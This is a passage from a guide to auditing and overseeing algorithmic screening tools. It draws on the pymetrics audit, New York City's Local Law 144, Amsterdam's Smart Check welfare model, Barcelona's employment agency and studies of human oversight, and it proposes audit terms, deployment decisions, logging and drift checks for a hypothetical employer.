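- **Legal.** Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest bind the auditor, as they do in finance.

Each of these safeguards has gaps. An auditor who receives enough intermediate calculations might be able to reconstruct the model from them, so the vendor and the auditor need a way to settle disputes about particular requests. Working on site is expensive. Contracts deter leaks but can't undo them. Still, vendors already accept similar risks from their own staff, who often leave to work for competitors. Casper and colleagues think good safeguards could reduce the risk from auditors to about that level.

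Secrecy agreements can also block audits, even though they are supposed to make audits possible. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from data they needed. An employer should therefore write an exception for auditors into the purchase contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

### How the scope decided the pymetrics audit

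The audit of pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, shows that good access can achieve a lot, though much still depends on the questions the auditors ask. In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University examined the company's code with its consent. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) call this a cooperative audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

Pymetrics paid for the audit, and the audit team took several steps to protect its independence. The university received all of the money, as a grant, before the team delivered its findings. The team kept its tests secret from the company. It had the final say over the text and could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem privately. It also put the contract and the budget online.

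The company claimed that every model it released had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in a pre-release test, whether clients took the top half of scores or the top 30%. The two sides agreed on five questions about that claim.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, and the training data contained no obvious proxies such as postcodes |
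| Could a client get a biased model released by supplying manipulated data? | The team tried and failed |
| Could pymetrics' staff release an unfair model, by mistake or on purpose? | The software didn't prevent it, but staff had to complete a checklist of over 100 questions and have a colleague review the model |
| Could the way the company prepares data distort the test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other ways of filling the gaps made little difference |

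Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but their conclusion rests on a small sample. The team received the working files for seven finished models. Six used consistent code, and the company had heavily modified the other for a client. Only one came with its data, and the team focused mostly on that one. Pymetrics picked five of the files itself and said it had chosen them at random. The team assumed that the company was acting in good faith, and later watched an employee build and release a model, which supported that assumption.

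The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the games predict how well people do a job and whether the four-fifths rule is a good measure of fairness, as well as the checks that pymetrics runs on real applicants after release. It excluded comparisons between combinations of race and sex because the company worried that choosing a less accurate model to protect groups the regulator didn't recognise could lead to a legal dispute.

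That last exclusion matters most because the company tested its models on past players who had volunteered their race and sex, and the team could not directly check whether those players resembled future applicants for a given job. The adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found among real applicants therefore doesn't contradict the audit, which checked a claim about the company's procedure before release.

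Wilson and colleagues listed the exclusions openly, so a reader of the full paper would not be misled, though someone who saw only "independently audited" on a sales page might be. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis of early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, concluded that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

### Local Law 144: why so few audits appeared

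New York City's law requiring a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools was the first real test of compulsory audits. In late 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each site, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool, and 11 had posted both.

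No posted audit was found for about 95% of the employers, but that doesn't show how many broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool. It may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, which covers only tools that carry enough weight in the decision, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report where nobody could find it. Or it may be breaking the law, perhaps without knowing the law exists. An outsider can confirm compliance but not noncompliance, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

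The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

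Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then did not post it. This is plausible because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while publishing a poor impact ratio could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

The published results are consistent with such selection, though they don't prove it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level for some group. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure counts ratios, while the auditors were describing tools. Many of the 13 distinct reports contained dozens of ratios, so the nine low ones could come from a single report or from as many as nine.

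### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked under the law in its first months and found that they disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing the problems it revealed, and some certified other people's audits. Several did more than one of these jobs.

The auditors disagreed most about whether to advise their clients. Some thought that an auditor who helps a client improve its system can no longer judge it independently, and pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others said they had to help the client sort out its data before they could do a decent audit. Both concerns are reasonable, and an employer can address them by hiring one firm to prepare the data and another to do the audit. Some early audits were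 even less independent, because another department of the employer's own company did them.

Auditors had the most trouble with data. The law makes employers responsible, but vendors often hold the records, and one auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get them. Some clients said they could not be biased because they did not record race or sex. One had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. Auditors also reported that people guessed applicants' race from their names, although the rules forbid it.

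The rules gave little guidance on which records to include. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee said the firm would never do this, but readers of the published ratios cannot check. Groves and colleagues recommend standards for auditors, a central public collection of reports, and duties for vendors as well as employers.

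### What the state found when it checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This is weak enforcement because applicants often can't tell whether a tool scored them, let alone whether the law covers the tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, though some companies may have had more than one. Even so, the difference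 is too large to put down to a few borderline judgements. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The state's auditors also called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants had no reason to complain.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an official who reads only the posted report can't see which tools the employer left out. DLA Piper, which advises companies on the law, tells clients to expect stricter enforcement and not to assume that an audit supplied by a vendor complies.

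### Terms to settle before the audit starts

The invented employer can begin with its own staff. They need nobody's permission to count how many applications recruiters opened, or to calculate the impact ratio for each job. It should then hire an outside auditor for the questions on which its own interests are strongest, such as whether the model should score finance applicants at all. The contract should cover these points:

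| Term | What to agree | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Cover the finance jobs, the current threshold and real applicants, and list every exclusion on the report's first page | A narrow audit that looks like general approval |
| Records | The auditor chooses them from a complete export | A flattering sample |
| Access | Queries to the current version, the vendor's test reports, and interviews with its engineers and the employer's recruiters | Reliance on the vendor's description |
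| Payment | A fixed fee, paid before the auditor delivers the findings | Pressure to soften the result |
| Publication | The auditor may publish after the vendor has had 30 days to fix problems; the vendor may remove only trade secrets and personal data | A report that disappears if it is unfavourable |
| Other work | The auditor sells no advice to the employer or the vendor during the audit or for a year afterwards | An auditor who is hoping for the next contract |

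The vendor may refuse some of this, but a limited audit can still be worth having. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose the access they had and the methods they used, because readers can't interpret the results without both. For instance, if the vendor insists on choosing the records, the report should say so next to the figures that came from them.

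## Deciding whether to deploy and checking the system in use

After the auditor reports, the employer has to decide whether to use the model. One named person with the authority to stop its use later should sign the decision, after comparing the audit results with limits the employer wrote down before the tests.

Without a named decision-maker, blame tends to fall on whoever used the software last. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they hadn't chosen the system.

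### From test results to a signed decision

The table sets the hypothetical employer's results beside limits it might have fixed in advance.

| Test | Limit set in advance | Warehouse jobs | Finance jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the same kind of job | At least one proper test | Vendor's test on 4,000 applications | None |
| Impact ratio | At least 0.80, unless chance could explain the gap | 0.88 | 0.60, and chance is an unlikely explanation |
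| Miss rate for any group | At most 20% | 30% for women aged 50 or over | Unknown |
| Applications rejected unread | None | All 150 below the threshold | All 220 below the threshold |

The model fails at least two tests for each job, but the employer can put the warehouse failures right by changing how it uses the score. If recruiters read every application, a low score no longer shuts out an older woman whom they would have wanted to meet. Reading everything would not rescue the finance model, because nobody has shown that its score says anything useful about finance applicants. The decision might read:

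> I conditionally approve version 3.2 of the screening model for warehouse jobs until 30 June 2027, and refuse it for finance jobs. In the warehouse tests the lowest impact ratio was 0.88, which meets our limit, but the model missed 30% of the women aged 50 or over whom recruiters wanted to meet, and our limit is 20%. Recruiters may therefore use the score only to decide which applications to read first. They must read all of them before choosing anyone for interview or rejecting anyone. By 28 February they must also pass a test in which some scores are deliberately wrong, or we will hide the scores from them. For finance jobs the impact ratio was 0.60 and we have no evidence that the score predicts good work, so recruiters will read those applications without it. We do not yet know whether the score predicts good warehouse work either, and I will review attendance and picking errors before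 renewing this approval. I will suspend the model if anyone breaks these conditions. Joan Pritchard, head of recruitment, 4 January 2027.

Without the ban on choosing interviewees early, recruiters could fill every interview slot before they reached the applicants with low scores. An auditor can also check each condition, but not a promise to "use the score responsibly".

These conditions make the model less valuable. If recruiters have to read all 600 warehouse applications anyway, the score saves them little time, and Pritchard could reasonably refuse the model because it is no longer worth the price.

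### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department chose its measure of fairness in advance, tested its model against that measure and stopped when the results were poor. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the case in 2025.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and to find problems in a larger share of cases. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed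 to show people how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

Amsterdam's safeguards were extensive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, reports that the city left sex, nationality and age out of the model and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city consulted Deloitte and its own Personal Data Commission, and both approved. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. When the model flagged a case, one employee would check whether it deserved investigation, another would investigate and a third would decide.

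For its measure of fairness, the city chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
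| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right than flags on Dutch applicants, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that they were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. A city that measured fairness by the middle row would have concluded that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

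The city had tested this model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

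The city's data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This nearly closed the gap between nationalities on the city's chosen measure. The city had not examined the gap between parents and other applicants, and that gap grew.

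The city then ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications over a few months in 2023, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and it wasn't noticeably better at choosing whom to investigate.

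Some of this was avoidable. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated the likelihood of wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the higher rate for women. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and the z-score would be only 1.4. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would give a z-score of 2.1. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing.

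Published accounts differ on whether the city could still compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. A silent run would have allowed the comparison.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found a biased model very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

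### Whether the checks worked or the project should not have begun

The favourable reading of Smart Check is that the city found the faults while they affected a limited number of people, and that an official with the power to stop the model did so. Many governments have learned of such faults only from journalists or courts. The city also had a reason to try the model, because it had projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

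Critics reply that the city should never have proposed the system it was testing. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some inputs but asked it in March 2022 to end the experiment. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was "disproportionate". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to judging people's future conduct from data about past behaviour. He also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, for example, no better off. He asked why the city didn't look instead for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, also suggests that preventing fraud might be a better aim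 than detecting it, though she finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using algorithms for detection.

The city could have examined part of this objection before building anything. If caseworkers flagged 70 of every 1,000 applicants and slightly more than half of those had done nothing wrong, even a perfect model would have spared about 40 people an investigation, though it might also have found some cases that caseworkers missed. Officials could have asked whether that benefit was large enough to justify scoring the other 930 applicants.

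The tests worked, but they could not determine whether the city had the right to score every applicant. Nobody who represented the applicants could refuse the scoring. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Green proposes that an agency first publish its case for using an algorithm, and that the public or an elected body then approve or reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve or reject surveillance technology in this way.

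Stopping also had a drawback, because Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers whose own decisions it had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

### Seven stages at Barcelona's employment agency

Amsterdam tested one model at one point in a longer process, whereas *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) followed candidates through a whole hiring process. The audit studied Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose analysts use a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. It used about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

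| Stage | What the agency could not check |
|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Whether the requirements excluded people unfairly, since it had no procedure for reviewing them |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Whether different analysts would have decided differently |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Which terms the analyst used |
| 4. TalentClue searches the candidates | How the platform matched and ranked people, and whether the analyst filtered by sex or age |
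| 5. TalentClue returns some profiles | Who was missing from the results |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Why the analyst included or excluded each person |
| 7. The employer chooses | What happened after the shortlist, in most cases |

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, so the ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.786. The ratio was 1.01 for lower-paid jobs and 0.83 for higher-paid ones. It was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time ones.

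The contrast with the overall figures is less clear than it looks. The agency did not systematically collect results after the shortlist, so the share of women among those hired may be unreliable. And an auditor who compared all women with all men at the shortlisting stage would have noticed a problem in some years. In 2017, the gap was about 6.5 percentage points, and the average shortlisting rate was about 18%. If the two groups were equal in size, about 21.3% of men and 14.8% of women were shortlisted, a ratio of 0.69.

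By 2022 the gap had fallen to about 1.3 points and the average rate to about 9%. Galdón-Clavell warns that the gap may have narrowed because competition for jobs was fiercer. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.87 for 2022, so the gap also narrowed in relative terms. A change in the mix of jobs could still explain the narrowing. Nobody had documented any retraining or deliberate correction, and an auditor who came only in 2017 would have reported very different findings from one who came only in 2022.

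The audit can't show whether the platform, the analysts or the employers caused the gaps. It had no data on candidates' qualifications, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's sex. The data also included no candidates aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce, though someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous evaluation with support from independent providers, and works at Eticas.ai, a firm that sells audits and could sell this service. Even so, the change between 2017 and 2022 is a good reason to evaluate continuously.

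The hypothetical employer can easily avoid several of Barcelona's gaps by recording recruiters' search terms and filters, keeping a list of the people each search left out, and switching off any filter for sex or age.

### When staff correct a score and when they follow it

The employer's approval depends on recruiters noticing when a low score is wrong. The EU AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them. The evidence is mixed on whether people can provide this oversight.

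The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide whether to order an investigation. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, but the fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been.

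Staff often caught scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited these families also opened a case far more often when the displayed score had been too low.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high, except in the top band. For the riskiest calls, the software displayed a label that required a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Staff investigated 66% of all calls with this label, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. The lower rate suggests that they caught some of the errors, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since the "correct" score was only the one the model was meant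 to produce.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did as well as they did because they heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the score existed. Recruits who have always worked with a score might do worse.

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and is much more pessimistic. Most of the research he cites finds that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher towards Black defendants when they did. Training reduces the tendency to defer to software but doesn't remove it. The task is also contradictory, because an organisation usually buys a model believing it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to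 catch its mistakes.

Recent hiring experiments mostly support him. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in an online experiment four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two of the qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without advice, participants chose the groups about equally often. When simulated AI advice always favoured one group for a well-paid job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even people who called the advice poor or unimportant sometimes changed their choices a great deal. But the qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing worse candidates. Few participants had much hiring experience.

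Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed AI advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that a fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, and concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

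Results from real recruiting are more favourable. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company that hides candidates' names, photographs and sex from its recruiters. They compared how often women and men in the CV database were selected, using a measure that equals 1 when both are selected equally often.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
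|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them and then also searched for themselves | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together were fairer than either alone. This conclusion is uncertain because recruiters decided when to skip the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The calculation compares the people selected with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a different mix of vacancies could produce the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. Kaya also works at Jobindex. The study is better evidence that recruiters improved on the software's list, since the ratio was 0.79 even when they chose only from its recommendations.

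These findings are consistent if we distinguish errors in single cases from patterns across many. A call worker who has just heard a frightening story can see that a low score doesn't match it. But a recruiter looking at one shortlist of good candidates can't see that the software's recommendations favor one group, because each is reasonable on its own. The employer should therefore rely on recruiters to catch individual mistakes, and use impact ratios and paired tests to detect bias.

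### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Green recommends that agencies test human oversight by experiment before they adopt an algorithm, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will use it. The invented employer can do a small version of this with its own recruiters:

1. Choose 200 past warehouse applications. Two experienced recruiters, who don't see the scores, should agree that 100 are strong and 100 are weak.
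2. Give each application to two other recruiters. One sees the correct score. The other sees a planted wrong one, low for a strong applicant and high for a weak one.
3. Spread the planted scores over several weeks of ordinary work. Recruiters who find an error in every second application will stop trusting any score, which they wouldn't do in normal use.
4. Tell recruiters that such tests take place, though not when, and don't use the results to discipline them.

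Using past applications means that no real applicant loses a job to a planted error. The results might be:

| Score the recruiter saw | Strong applicants put forward | Weak applicants put forward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Wrong | 60 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

Recruiters still put forward most of the 100 strong applicants with wrongly low scores, but they passed over 25 because of those scores. That number should be compared with a limit set in advance. If the limit was 10, the recruiters have failed, and under Pritchard's decision they lose access to the scores.

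A milder remedy is to have recruiters record their own view of each application before they see its score. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved decisions. The employer should then repeat the test to see whether the change helped.

Some errors should be obvious, to check that recruiters are reading at all. Wilson, Sim and colleagues included one clearly unqualified candidate in every set, whom the AI never recommended. Participants chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%. The researchers excluded those trials because the participants hadn't been paying attention, but an employer should count such lapses because inattentive recruiters reject real applicants.

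The share of scores that recruiters overrule is a poor substitute for this test. If recruiters never overrule the model, it may be excellent, or they may be accepting its scores without checking them. Frequent overruling may correct the model's errors or add new ones.

### Logs and drift

After approval, the employer needs records from which someone else could reconstruct any decision. For each application, the log should hold:

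- the application as the model received it, the score, the model's version and the threshold
- the recruiter's name, when the recruiter opened the application and for how long
- the recruiter's view before seeing the score, the final decision and the reason for any disagreement
- any search terms and filters, with a list of the people they left out

The employer should store applicants' race and sex separately, where recruiters can't see them. The EU Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but an applicant may bring a claim after that, so the employer should keep the logs until the deadline for claims has passed.

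The logs can reveal drift, a change in the people, data or use that makes earlier tests unreliable. Banks often measure it with the population stability index. They sort scores into bands and compare each band's share at the time of the test, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large one. Suppose the warehouse scores shift like this:

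| Score | Share when tested | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| 40 to 59 | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| 60 to 79 | 45% | 40% | 0.006 |
| 80 or more | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |

The total is about 0.05, which counts as stable. Yet the share of applicants below the threshold of 60 has risen from 25% to 35%. If the employer still rejected everyone below it, 14 applicants would now be rejected for every 10 before. The employer should track the share on each side of its threshold as well as the index.

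Neither figure shows whether the scores are still right. The employer needs outcomes to check that, such as attendance after six months, as well as recruiters' views of low-scoring applications they read without seeing the score. It should also recalculate the impact ratio for each job as applications accumulate, and check whether recruiters are spending less time on each application.

Frequent checks will produce false alarms. An employer that compares four pairs of groups every month makes 48 comparisons a year. If it treats a gap as a warning when chance alone would produce one that large 5% of the time, it should expect about 2.4 warnings a year (48 × 0.05) even if nothing is wrong. A single warning should prompt someone to look at the cases. A warning that persists for a second month, or a very large gap, is a better reason to suspend the model.

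### Appeals and their reversal rate

Appeals bring in facts missing from the logs, such as a job the software failed to read from a CV. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the organisation changes its decision. It is useful only alongside other figures, because people who appeal are not typical of those rejected.

Suppose the employer rejects 150 warehouse applicants. Twenty appeal, and a recruiter who took no part in the first decision reverses eight of the rejections, or 40%. That rate may not apply to the 130 people who didn't appeal, so the same recruiter rereads a random 50 of their applications and finds three mistakes, or 6%. Six per cent of 130 is about eight, so roughly half of all the mistakes came to light through appeals. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only three mistakes, but it is much better than assuming that everyone who didn't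 appeal was satisfied with the decision.

A very low reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were good or that the reviewer approves everything. Planted errors can also show which is true. There may be few appeals only because applicants don't know they can appeal, so the employer should record how many letters explained how to appeal, how long each appeal took and whether the job was still open when the applicant won.

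When an appeal reveals a fault that could affect others, the employer should search the logs for everyone the fault affected and correct those decisions without waiting for more appeals. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center article, and correcting an error on that scale through individual appeals is slow.

### What should trigger a new audit

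A yearly audit can come eleven months too late, so the approval should list the changes that require new tests and the tests each change requires. These are suggestions for the warehouse model.

| Change | What to do before relying on the score again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model, its instructions or any language model beneath it | Repeat the accuracy tests, impact ratios and paired tests |
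| New threshold | Recalculate miss rates and impact ratios at that threshold |
| New kind of job or source of applicants | Treat it as a new use that needs its own approval |
| Share of applicants below the threshold moves by more than five points | Find the cause, and test recent applications against outcomes |
| Impact ratio for a job falls below 0.80 and chance is an unlikely explanation | Suspend the model for that job and bring in the outside auditor |
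| Appeals or random rereading reveal the same error several times | Correct every affected case and test the repair |
| Recruiters fail a planted-error test, or new recruiters join | Hide the scores until the recruiters pass |

Correcting a model also changes it, so the employer should test the corrected model on cases that weren't used to design the correction. Amsterdam's reweighting looked successful on the old applications but failed on new ones.

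The employer also has to plan for periods when the model is off. Recruiters will need time to read the applications in some other order. The employer should measure the impact ratio of the recruiters' unaided decisions beforehand, or it won't know whether suspending the model makes decisions fairer.

If it withdraws the model for good, it should correct what it has told the public. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chooses cases better than staff. Results from the pilot had contradicted both claims almost two years earlier.
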